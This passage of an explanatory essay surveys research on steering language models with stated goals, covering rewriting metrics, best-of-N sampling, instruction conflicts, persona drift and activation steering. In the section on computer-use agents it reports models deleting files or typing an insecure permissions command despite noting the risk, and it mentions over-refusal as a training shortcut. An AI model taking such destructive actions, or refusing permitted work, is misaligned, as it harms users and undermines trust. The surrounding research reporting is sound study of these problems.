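The encouragement seems to add 5 points, but a paraphrase alone changed the result by 6, so the clinic has little reason to credit the encouragement yet. It would need to test several paraphrases to learn how much phrasing usually matters. If ten versions of the bare goal gave between 20% and 36%, the 34% would be unremarkable and the 62% would stand out. The clinic could also replace the example with an equally long opening that isn't reassuring, to find out whether the example worked through its tone or merely by being there.

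## How close does the text come to the stated goal?

The clinic can tell from the number of reassuring openings that a goal statement moved its leaflets in the right direction. The count doesn't show whether the leaflets became more reassuring than the clinic wanted, or also became longer or harder to read. To find that out, the clinic would need a definite target and scores for several properties. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues built a test of this kind for rewriting tasks in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*.

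### Texts and goals as points

Chang and colleagues compute four properties of each text with fixed formulas:

- reading difficulty, from sentence length and syllables per word
- formality, from parts of speech (nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it)
- lexical diversity, from how soon the text starts to repeat its vocabulary
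- length in words

They collected 8,303 source texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television recaps, and rescaled each property so that the middle 95% of these texts runs from 0 to 1. For reading difficulty, 0 is US school grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509 words. Each text and each goal is then a point with four coordinates, one for each property.

Let $\mathbf{z}_0$ be the source text, $\mathbf{z}^*$ the target and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ the model's output. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the target:

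$$\text{steering error} = \lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert.$$

This single number doesn't distinguish a text that stopped short from one that went off to the side. With $\mathbf{u}$ as the direction from the source to the target, two further measures separate these faults:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert (\mathbf{z}^* - \hat{\mathbf{z}}) \cdot \mathbf{u} \rvert}{\lVert \mathbf{z}^* - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to } \mathbf{u}}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{z}_0 \rVert}.$$

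Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a fraction of the change the user asked for. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that is a side effect.

Suppose an editor has a text that scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for both. It is 0.1 short on difficulty and 0.3 too formal, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.32. The table compares this rewrite with one that changes the text less and with the original text.

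| Output (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold rewrite (0.6, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Timid rewrite (0.4, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Unchanged text (0.3, 0.3) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0, because nothing moved |

Both rewrites raise formality as much as difficulty, so they move at 45 degrees to the requested direction. Orthogonality is the sine of that angle, so 0.71 means equal movement along the requested line and away from it, not that 71% of the change was unwanted. The bold rewrite is much better calibrated than the timid one but no closer to the target, because its larger increase in difficulty came with a larger increase in formality.

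### How far the models missed

The main test has 2,048 requests, from 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Each request specifies changes of between 0.1 and 0.7 in three properties and no change in the fourth. The prompt describes the three changes in words, such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. Since these words don't specify exact amounts, Chang and colleagues group the scores into matching bands before measuring the error. The prompt also includes an instruction to change nothing else, "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural or otherwise awkward".

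Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, while choosing a random level for each property would have given 0.770. Leaving the source text unchanged, a stricter baseline, would typically give an error of roughly 0.6, because the sampling rules imply an average requested change of about 0.35 per property. This estimate ignores the grouping into bands, but it suggests that the rewrites closed only a modest part of the distance to the target. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median error of all the models, at 0.429.

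Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but side effects hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718, and even its typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. As with the two rewrites in the table, better calibration reduced the total error only slightly because so much of the change was still unrequested.

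Part of the error may come from the formulas. The formality score depends only on parts of speech, so replacing "kids" with "children" does not raise it. When Chang and colleagues had a judge model compare originals and rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas on the direction of change in 84% of cases for length, 73% for both formality and reading difficulty, and 67% for lexical diversity. The absolute errors are therefore less reliable than comparisons between requests or remedies, which use the same formulas throughout.

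### Harder texts also become more formal

When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Difficulty and formality tend to go together in ordinary writing, but the formulas that measure them don't require it. For example, a long, rambling sentence full of pronouns and adverbs scores as difficult but informal.

This tendency makes some goals harder to reach than others. Llama 3.3 70B's median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same pattern.

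One request was to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. Llama 3.1 8B made it more formal by using longer words, which made it harder to read. It changed the opening, "well this happened last night past midnight", to "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight." The average word in the post grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which by itself adds about seven school grades to the difficulty score.

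The prompt in this test explicitly ruled out making the text more formal, although an editor who asks for a harder text may not mind that change, and many would probably expect it. In a preliminary analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, many of the correlations between properties changed sign after Chang and colleagues accounted for the source text and the instruction. This suggests that the model introduces links of its own and doesn't simply copy those in the source texts.

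### Better prompts and more attempts

Chang and colleagues tested eight prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Some had the model propose edits before rewriting, some listed specific edits such as using fewer contractions, and one made only a vague request such as "higher-quality". The largest reported improvement in calibration came from listing specific edits and dropping the ban on other changes, which cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The ban had probably made the model too cautious about the changes it was supposed to make. The listed edits also specify how to reach the goal, so the gain doesn't come only from stating the goal better. Some prompts reduced orthogonality slightly, but it stayed high with all of them.

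In best-of-N sampling, the prompt stays the same, but the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one that scores closest to the target. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that the far stronger GPT-4.1 achieved with one. Its median orthogonality fell to 0.673, also lower than any model's in a single attempt. After that, each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so with 128 versions it was still about 0.25 or higher.

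The result shows that the model could already write texts closer to the target from the same prompt, but seldom did. If 2% of a model's outputs hit a target, the chance of getting at least one such text is about 8% with four samples and about 92% with 128. In the reweighting of the clinic's leaflets, the goal statement changed how common each opening was, whereas best-of-N leaves those frequencies unchanged and discards the texts that miss the target.

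The method depends on a reliable score. Counting syllables is easy and exact, so the chosen text is the closest by that measure. For a goal such as "encourage bookings", the clinic would need a judge model, and the highest of the 128 ratings would partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

### Training on the error

If the right outputs exist but are rare, training might make them common. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to minimise steering error in a simpler test with two properties, reading difficulty and formality. Each request changed only one of them. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on texts not in the training set. These averages are not comparable with the medians from the four-property test.

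| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the average error by 60%, to well below what 128 attempts could achieve without it. Almost all of the improvement came from moving the right distance. Average orthogonality did not improve, and was slightly higher after training. (The text of the paper gives the trained model's figure as 0.121, but in the table of results that number belongs to best-of-128.)

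The untrained model's orthogonality is low partly because the model returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, and an unchanged text has no side effects. Without those copies, its average would rise from 0.147 to about 0.17, close to the 0.160 of the trained model, which never returned the text unchanged. The trained model's side effects can't be large in absolute terms either, because its outputs were on average only 0.119 from their targets, counting every kind of error.

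Rewarding only one of the two components made the other worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a miscalibration of 1.463, worse than the 1 it would have scored by returning every text unchanged.

The trained model still took shortcuts. When asked to make a news article much more informal, it wrote that a singer was "totally getting roasted" and added so many filler phrases that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. Formality fell by 17 points, as requested, but reading difficulty rose from grade 9.9 to 12.6. The untrained model had copied the same article word for word.

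Chang and colleagues also report that training helped the model control difficulty and formality independently. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 when a request moved the two properties in the same direction and 0.330 when it moved them in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mainly because side effects became more common on the easier, same-direction requests, while barely falling on the harder, opposite-direction ones.

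### Texts that people can't get a model to write

In these experiments a program wrote the prompts, so they don't show how close a person would get by reading each output and trying again. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested this directly. They start by splitting a user's disappointment into two parts. Let $r$ be the score a user would give an output, $r^*_X$ the score of the best possible output, $r^*_S$ the score of the best one the model can produce, and $r(h)$ the score of the one the user actually gets. Then

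$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_S - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

If the ideal headline would score 10, the model's best headline 9 and the user's final headline 5, 1 point of the loss is due to the model's limits and 4 points are due to the difficulty of steering it (the steerability gap). A model that can write only one headline has no steerability gap, so the size of the gap means little unless the loss from the model's limits is also known.

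Vafa and colleagues took their targets from the model's own output to isolate the steerability gap. They had a language model rewrite a news headline in a particular style and tone, then showed people the original and the rewrite. Each person had five attempts to prompt the same model to turn the original into the rewrite. Their prompts could not include the new words in the target headline, so they could not simply dictate it. The study covered 118 target headlines and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

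A separate group of people gave the headlines an average rating of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, and would have been very satisfied with the headline in 18% of cases. Practice over the five attempts didn't help. Raters judged the last headline closer to the target than the first 47% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points, which is consistent with chance.

This test is hard because participants had to reproduce one exact headline without using its wording, whereas someone who wants a playful headline would accept many. The results are therefore better evidence about precise targets than about goals such as "make it more formal". They also don't show whether the model failed to follow a good prompt or the participant failed to write one.

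The same paper gives some evidence on that from a larger study of ten image generators, with 277 people and 554 target images. In 54% of cases, the first prompt described the target image better than it described the image the model produced, so participants had often asked for the right thing. Even so, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases.

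Vafa and colleagues then asked how much of the improvement came from learning to steer. They gave GPT-4o a user's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the target or any of the images. With as many rewrites as the user made, the best variation achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. Much of the apparent learning is therefore probably best-of-N sampling done by hand, in which users varied the prompt and one variation happened to land closer to the target.

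People may also find it easier to choose an image than to describe one. In another experiment with 500 people, some participants picked from image variations suggested by the system instead of rewriting the prompt. After reinforcement learning tuned the suggestions, this more than doubled the average improvement. The final image was then closer to the goal than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. It is an open question whether offering a choice of drafts would work as well for text.

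### How many samples it takes to call a target unreachable

If nobody has gotten a model to write a certain text, the model may be unable to write it, or people may not have tried enough prompts. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft. An output value is reachable from a starting prompt if some allowed sequence of further inputs produces it within a chosen margin of error. A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. The paper treats calibration, meaning that the output follows directly from the setting the user chose, as a separate assumption. For example, a model might be able to produce every level of formality and still not give the level a user asked for.

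Nobody can try every prompt, so they derive how many random samples are enough. If the scale has $N$ bands, then

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

samples will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, include every band that turns up with probability $p$ or more. For ten bands of formality, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to 104 samples. If none of the 104 texts falls in the most formal band, the user can be 95% confident that the prompts being sampled lead there less than 5% of the time. A rare text could still exist, which is the situation that best-of-N exploits. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their own tests on text and images that models are seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results depend heavily on the model and the task.

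### How much room the baseline leaves

A stated goal can also push a model toward one end of a scale without specifying a point on it. Miehling and colleagues measured this with personas. In the system message, they wrote "You abide by the following principles" and listed one or more statements, such as "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others". They then asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say other statements about the same trait. They tested 32 traits and opinions in both directions on six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft.

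For each trait they compare three distributions of answers: the model's baseline $p$, its answers under steering $p_k$ with $k$ statements, and the extreme $\hat{p}^{+}$ in which every answer fits the trait. The steerability index is

$$\gamma^{+}_k = \frac{W(p, \hat{p}^{+}) - W(p_k, \hat{p}^{+})}{W(\hat{p}^{+}, \hat{p}^{-})},$$

where $W$ is a distance between distributions and $\hat{p}^{-}$ is the opposite extreme. When answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1, this is roughly the steered score minus the baseline score. A model that moves from 0.8 to 0.9 thus gets an index of 0.1, even though it has covered half of the distance available.

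A single statement shifted Llama 3 8B by 0.22 on average toward a trait and by 0.56 away from it. For IBM's Granite 7B, the shifts were only 0.05 and 0.16. Most models shifted further away from a trait than toward it. More statements usually increased the effect, but it levelled off sooner in the more advanced models, possibly because one or two statements were enough. In one of the Phi-3 models, adding statements sometimes reduced the effect.

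The change also appeared in free text. Llama 3 8B usually gave a neutral reply to the question about starting arguments. After one statement about ignoring other people's needs, it answered, "Yeah! I love to stir the pot and get into debates with others."

These are large shifts, but the test has no target between the extremes, so it can't detect overshooting. It also measures only the trait the prompt was meant to change. If a statement about enjoying confrontation also changed the model's politics, the index would not show it.

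### Side effects in more recent work

All these measurements come from older models. The models in the persona and headline studies date from 2024. The newest models in the rewriting test, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, came out in spring 2025, so they were about 18 months old in October 2026. Neither newer nor larger models had reduced side effects much by spring 2025, but we can't tell from that trend how current models would do.

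*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (September 2026) gives more recent evidence on the same problem in a different task. Its risk personas affected unrelated choices, such as the colour of a user's phone case, in all eight commercial and five open-weight models. The researchers then tried to hold colour constant with two prompts, one stating a definite preference, such as for muted finishes, and the other stating that the user had no colour preference.

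The five open-weight models were tested on 477 invented scenarios. With a definite preference, the probability of an unrelated choice moved by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of scenarios for any model. With a statement of no preference, it moved that much in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference even when the attitude to risk still influenced their choices.

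The study is newer, but one of its five models, Qwen3 32B, was also in the rewriting test. Choosing a phone case is also very different from rewriting a paragraph. If the result carries over, an editor who wants a harder text without extra formality would do better to name the formality to keep, such as "as informal as a text message", than to forbid other changes. None of these studies tested this on rewriting. Naming the formality could also weaken the change the editor wants. When the persona prompt stated a definite preference on the unrelated attribute, Qwen3 32B's response to the attribute that was supposed to matter fell by up to 18%.

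## Does a stated goal hold against other instructions and trained habits?

In most of the experiments so far, little in the prompt conflicted with the goal. In everyday use, the prompt also contains other instructions and sometimes a long conversation, and the model's training favours certain ways of answering. The clinic might use its system message to ask for leaflets that encourage bookings but are also frank about the risks. A patient might then ask only about the risks, or spend twenty messages describing a fear of surgery.

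A language model calculates each token from all the text before it, including the stated goal, the operator's other instructions and the conversation so far. Nothing in that calculation gives the goal priority. Markers identify which messages came from the operator and which from the user, but these are also tokens, and they affect the output only as far as training has made the model respond to them. A goal that overrides conflicting instructions in one model may therefore not do so in another.

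### Adding a request for balance

In JANUS, Giannouris and colleagues tested the first kind of conflict in the clinic example, using Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the institution's role and objective in the system message and added an instruction to cover all the facts, avoid framing bias, and neither soften nor amplify any benefit, cost or risk. The table shows the shifts from the neutral baseline with and without this instruction.

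| Measure | Qwen3 8B, goal alone | Qwen3 8B, goal and balance | Llama 3.1 8B, goal alone | Llama 3.1 8B, goal and balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| Ordering | 0.092 | −0.027 | 0.085 | 0.043 |
| Emphasis | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.146 | 0.054 |
| Selection | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Numbers lost | −0.005 | −0.034 | 0.027 | 0.004 |

The request for balance removed nearly two-thirds of the framing shift in both models. The remaining shift is equivalent to about one in 15 matched sentences becoming goal-favouring for Qwen, and one in 12 for Llama. The request didn't mention order, but it halved Llama's ordering shift and reversed Qwen's, so that Qwen put adverse facts slightly earlier than in its neutral summaries. With both instructions, Qwen also kept about 3 percentage points more of the source's numbers than at baseline.

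Giannouris and colleagues report no significance tests for the remaining shifts. The 95% interval around Qwen's original ordering shift extended about 0.04 on either side, so a reversal of 0.027 could be due to chance. They also didn't add the request for balance to the neutral prompt, which would have shown its effect when there is no goal to oppose. No readers compared the new summaries, so it is unclear how much persuasiveness the institution would lose by asking for balance.

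### Caution prompts for agents

A similar remedy exists for computer-use agents, language models that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 tasks that a careful assistant would question or refuse. In one, the user wants to protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them. In another, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and agents that guessed from the names often deleted all the files.

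A judge model recorded whether the agent set out to do the undesired thing ("blind goal-directedness") and whether it succeeded ("completion"). Lower is better on both measures. On average, the models set out to do the undesired thing in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%.

Shayegani and colleagues then added a caution to the system message, telling the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. A second version also told it to pause and reflect before each step. GPT-4.1's rate of blind goal-directedness fell from 84.4% to 44.4%, and its completion rate fell from 54.1% to 31.1%. For Claude Opus 4, the reflective version cut blind goal-directedness from 63.3% to 21.1%. Most other models improved less, and Qwen2.5 7B became slightly worse with the reflective version.

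A caution prompt could also make agents abandon harmless work. The fall in completion isn't evidence of this, because it counts only undesired actions. This experiment couldn't detect the problem, since the researchers designed every task to provoke a mistake. To check for it, an operator would need to run the same prompts on ordinary tasks.

The agents' written reasoning shows how a caution can fail even when it has some effect. With the first version, o4-mini noted that opening the confidential files to everyone was insecure, recommended a setting that gave only the owner access, and then typed the insecure command anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it. In the files example, the agent defeated the user's stated goal by following the method the user prescribed,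 so "blind goal-directedness" is partly obedience to the method. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may respond differently.

### When the system message and the user disagree

A leaflet can encourage bookings and still be frank, so the goal and the request for balance are at least partly compatible. Tests of conflicting instructions usually use instructions that can't both be followed. For *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of this kind, such as answering in English and answering in Spanish. They tested each pair with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped the two. Programs checked which instruction each reply followed.

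All eight models followed the instructions more than 94% of the time when nothing contradicted them. When another message contradicted the system message, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the most compliant model. A model that reliably follows an instruction on its own may therefore not follow it when another message contradicts it.

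To find out whether the system message carried any authority of its own, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first. They subtracted this rate from the rate of following the system message:

- Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 E4B followed the system message 19 to 45 percentage points more often than this control.
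- Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 E2B showed almost no difference.
- Qwen2.5 7B and two Llama models followed it 15 to 29 points less often.

Gemma 3 27B has no separate system role. Its software adds the system text to the user's message, which probably explains why it showed no difference.

The negative results could also arise because the control puts both instructions in one message, while the conflict test puts them in two. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) show in *Position, Role or Label?* that this difference alone can change which instruction a model follows. They tested 14 open-weight Qwen and gpt-oss models, keeping the wording of each instruction fixed while changing its position, the type of message that carried it and the label in front of it. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether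 it reasoned first. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If Llama responds similarly, splitting the message could account for much of its apparent disregard for the system message.

Laddha and colleagues' results also make it hard to recommend one safe place in a prompt for a goal. The Qwen models usually followed a later message over an opening line from the operator. Qwen3 14B followed the operator in only 6% of these conflicts without reasoning and 17% with it. The gpt-oss models usually followed the operator when they acted at all. But in tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first in a labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

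In one trial, five sources each requested a different naming style for data fields. Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, used the style requested in a configuration that a tool had returned, rather than the operator's or the user's. Models also seldom mention such conflicts, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction. A search for typical phrases found that at most 2.9% of replies to two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

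These tests probably exaggerate how completely a goal such as "encourage bookings" would be overridden, because a field name can have only one style, while a summary can be slightly more favourable and still cover every drawback. When two conflicting lines shared the system message, models followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. Yet the request for balance in JANUS also came second in the system message, and it greatly reduced the framing shift in Qwen3 8B, which both studies tested.

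Compliance is higher in some other tests. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, and on average models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases. Its system messages include rules such as never using a certain word, and a user may try to break the rule directly or indirectly, for instance by asking for a couple of examples when the forbidden word is "example". A model can often keep this kind of rule by declining the request, which is easier than carrying out one of two opposite instructions. The result is therefore compatible with the 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, but it shows that such low compliance isn't typical of models in general.

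### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by priority, usually with the system message above the user and the user above text returned by tools. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models this way, which may be why they favor the operator's instructions more often than the Qwen models do. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two families differ in many other ways.

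Better evidence comes from testing the same model before and after training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions, generating new attacks as training went on. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which cut the failure rate by almost two-thirds. They warn that models can learn shortcuts in this kind of training, such as refusing too much, but they report improved helpfulness on general safety evaluations and little loss of other abilities.

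*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training on conflicts in which each side sets a task. In one, the system message instructs the model to put the user's message inside text tags, while the user's message instructs it to swap the upper and lower case of the system message. The desired reply puts tags around the user's sentence without carrying it out. The researchers trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred reply more likely and a rejected one less likely. Both models then followed the hierarchy better on four benchmarks, including IH-Benchmark, that contain kinds of conflict absent from the training data.

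These "goals" are instructions for processing text rather than outcomes such as higher enrolment. The training should help a model keep to an operator's goal when the user directly contradicts it. Its effect is less clear when the user's request would lead the model away from the goal without contradicting it, as when a patient asks which risks are the most serious.

### When comfort replaces the answer

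The model's usual way of answering can also override a stated goal, even when no instruction opposes it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measured this in requests for advice. In one example, a frightened user has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful reply might tell them to file for unemployment benefits that day and calculate their monthly spending. A reply that only tells them to take their time and lean on friends may be kind, but it doesn't answer the question.

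Ariel and Laban scored replies with a deletion test. Raters imagined removing every purely supportive sentence, then judged on a scale from 0 to 3 how far support had displaced practical help. A score of 2 meant the remaining reply was noticeably thin, and 3 meant almost nothing was left. Help counted as displaced if two raters' scores averaged at least 2. This test allows any amount of warmth as long as the reply also contains practical help.

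The benchmark has 230 scenarios. In 130 of them, a practical fact, such as a missed eligibility cutoff, rules out the obvious answer, and in half of those the user is also distressed. In another 35, the user only wants comfort, so a reply fails if it offers unrequested solutions. The remaining 65 have neither such a constraint nor a distressed user, and replies were displaced in only 0.7% of them. The table shows the failure rates for eight of the 18 models.

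| Model | Constraint, no distress | Constraint and distress | User only wants comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron | 3.1% | 7.7% | 37.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% | 34.3% |

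The second column is the clearest measure of empathy displacing help, because a typical failure in the first is to encourage a plan that can't work, which may have little to do with emotion. Across both columns, six of the seven models that Ariel and Laban class as frontier models failed in under 1% of scenarios, and the exception was the older GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in 32.3%, compared with 2.3% for the later GPT-5.4-mini. This habit is therefore mainly a problem of older and smaller models.

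The last column shows the opposite and more persistent habit of offering solutions when the user wanted comfort. DeepSeek-V3 did this in 8 of 35 scenarios, though it never offered comfort in place of practical help. With so few scenarios, small differences in this column mean little. GPT-5.4's 5.7%, for example, is two replies.

These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Ariel and Laban wrote the scenarios to make this failure likely. They also tested only the first reply and used no system message. An operator could try adding a sentence that asks for practical steps, but the benchmark doesn't show how well that would work.

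Ariel and Laban looked for the source of the habit by comparing three versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model released at several stages of training. On the scenarios with both a constraint and distress, the version trained only on ordinary text failed 52.3% of the time. The rate was the same after training on example replies and fell to 13.8% after preference training. So this model had the habit before chat training, which reduced it. Judge models scored these versions, and in the main experiment they agreed only moderately with outside raters on displacement, but their errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

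### Over a long conversation

A goal in the system message can lose influence as a conversation grows, even though it stays in the prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself in 2024 and found that it drifted significantly within eight rounds. They suspected attention decay, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights in each calculation add up to 1, so as the conversation grows, a fixed number of instruction tokens shares that total with more and more other tokens.

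A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the system message has $n$ tokens, the conversation has $m$, and each system token gets $w$ times the weight of a conversation token. The system message's share of the attention is then

$$\frac{nw}{nw + m}.$$

With $n = 50$ and $w = 10$, the share is 50% after 500 tokens of conversation and about 5% after 10,000. This calculation shows why fading is plausible, but real attention weights depend on the content and vary throughout the model, so a model could keep giving an instruction most of the weight.

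*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also found drift when a Gemini, a GPT and a DeepSeek model were told to be cold or sarcastic for 100 turns. All three became warmer and more humanlike under the cold prompt. The sarcastic style also softened, though least in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model gradually moved closer to its trained default, the way it behaved without a style prompt.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models assigned a character also returned towards the baseline, especially in conversations about a task. Their accuracy on a general test of instruction following fluctuated but did not clearly decline. A model can therefore lose its assigned character while still following new requests well, and an operator who checks only whether the latest answer follows the request could miss the change.

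Long conversations can also move a model away from its default behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations and found that many drifted from their usual assistant manner. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Fading attention to the system message can't fully explain this drift, because the assistant manner comes from training. The accumulated text must also pull the model towards a different style.

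Repeating the instruction is an obvious remedy. In *ContextEcho*, inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens just before the next request moved all the models back towards their usual manner. Shortening the earlier conversation by compacting it did not do so reliably. An operator could similarly restate a goal every few turns, and the Qwen models' tendency to follow later messages suggests that this would help with them. But these experiments tracked personas and styles, so we still don't know how quickly a goal such as "encourage bookings" fades or how often an operator would need to repeat it.

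## Is prompting weaker than other ways of steering a model?

People who call prompting weak may mean that it has a smaller effect than other methods, that it causes more side effects, that users can't finely adjust its strength, or that other text overrides it more easily. These claims need separate evidence, because a method can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Training outperformed prompting in the rewriting tests and roughly matched it in the persuasion experiments, but neither comparison included methods that act inside the model.

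### How the alternatives work

A language model computes each token in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. To steer by a difference of means, the clinic would collect some reassuring leaflets and some that aren't reassuring, run both sets through the model and average the activations at one layer. The steering direction is the difference between the averages:

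$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{reassuring}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other}}.$$

When the model writes a new leaflet, the software adds a multiple of this direction at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) and (2, 2). The direction would be (2, −1), and with $\alpha = 0.5$ an activation of (3, 3) would become (4, 2.5). The later layers compute from the changed numbers, which makes reassuring words more likely. The direction also contains anything else that distinguishes the two sets. If the reassuring leaflets were also shorter, adding $v$ might shorten the new leaflet too.

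Classifier-free guidance leaves the activations alone and changes the token probabilities. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it from image generators. At each step the software runs the model both with and without the goal $g$, then multiplies the gap between the two log-probabilities by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\log \hat{p}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, g) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big].$$

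It then rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. A factor of 0 gives the baseline and a factor of 1 gives the ordinary goal-conditioned output. Factors above 1 exaggerate the difference between them.

For example, suppose the next word can only be "safe" or "risky". Their baseline probabilities are 20% and 80%, and adding the goal changes these to 40% and 60%. The goal therefore multiplies the first probability by 2 and the second by 0.75. Guidance raises these multipliers to the power $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 3$, the weights are $0.2 \times 2^3 = 1.6$ and $0.8 \times 0.75^3 \approx 0.34$, which rescale to 83% and 17%.

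In the earlier example of the clinic's leaflets, the goal raised the share of leaflets with reassuring openings from 10% to 29%. If guidance could act on whole openings, a factor of 2 would raise that share to 57% and a factor of 3 to 81%. In practice, guidance acts on one token at a time, so its effect on whole leaflets is harder to calculate. Guidance also magnifies every other difference the goal makes, including side effects.

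Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small number of additional ones. The model then produces that kind of output without a goal stated in the prompt, but a new goal usually requires another round of training.

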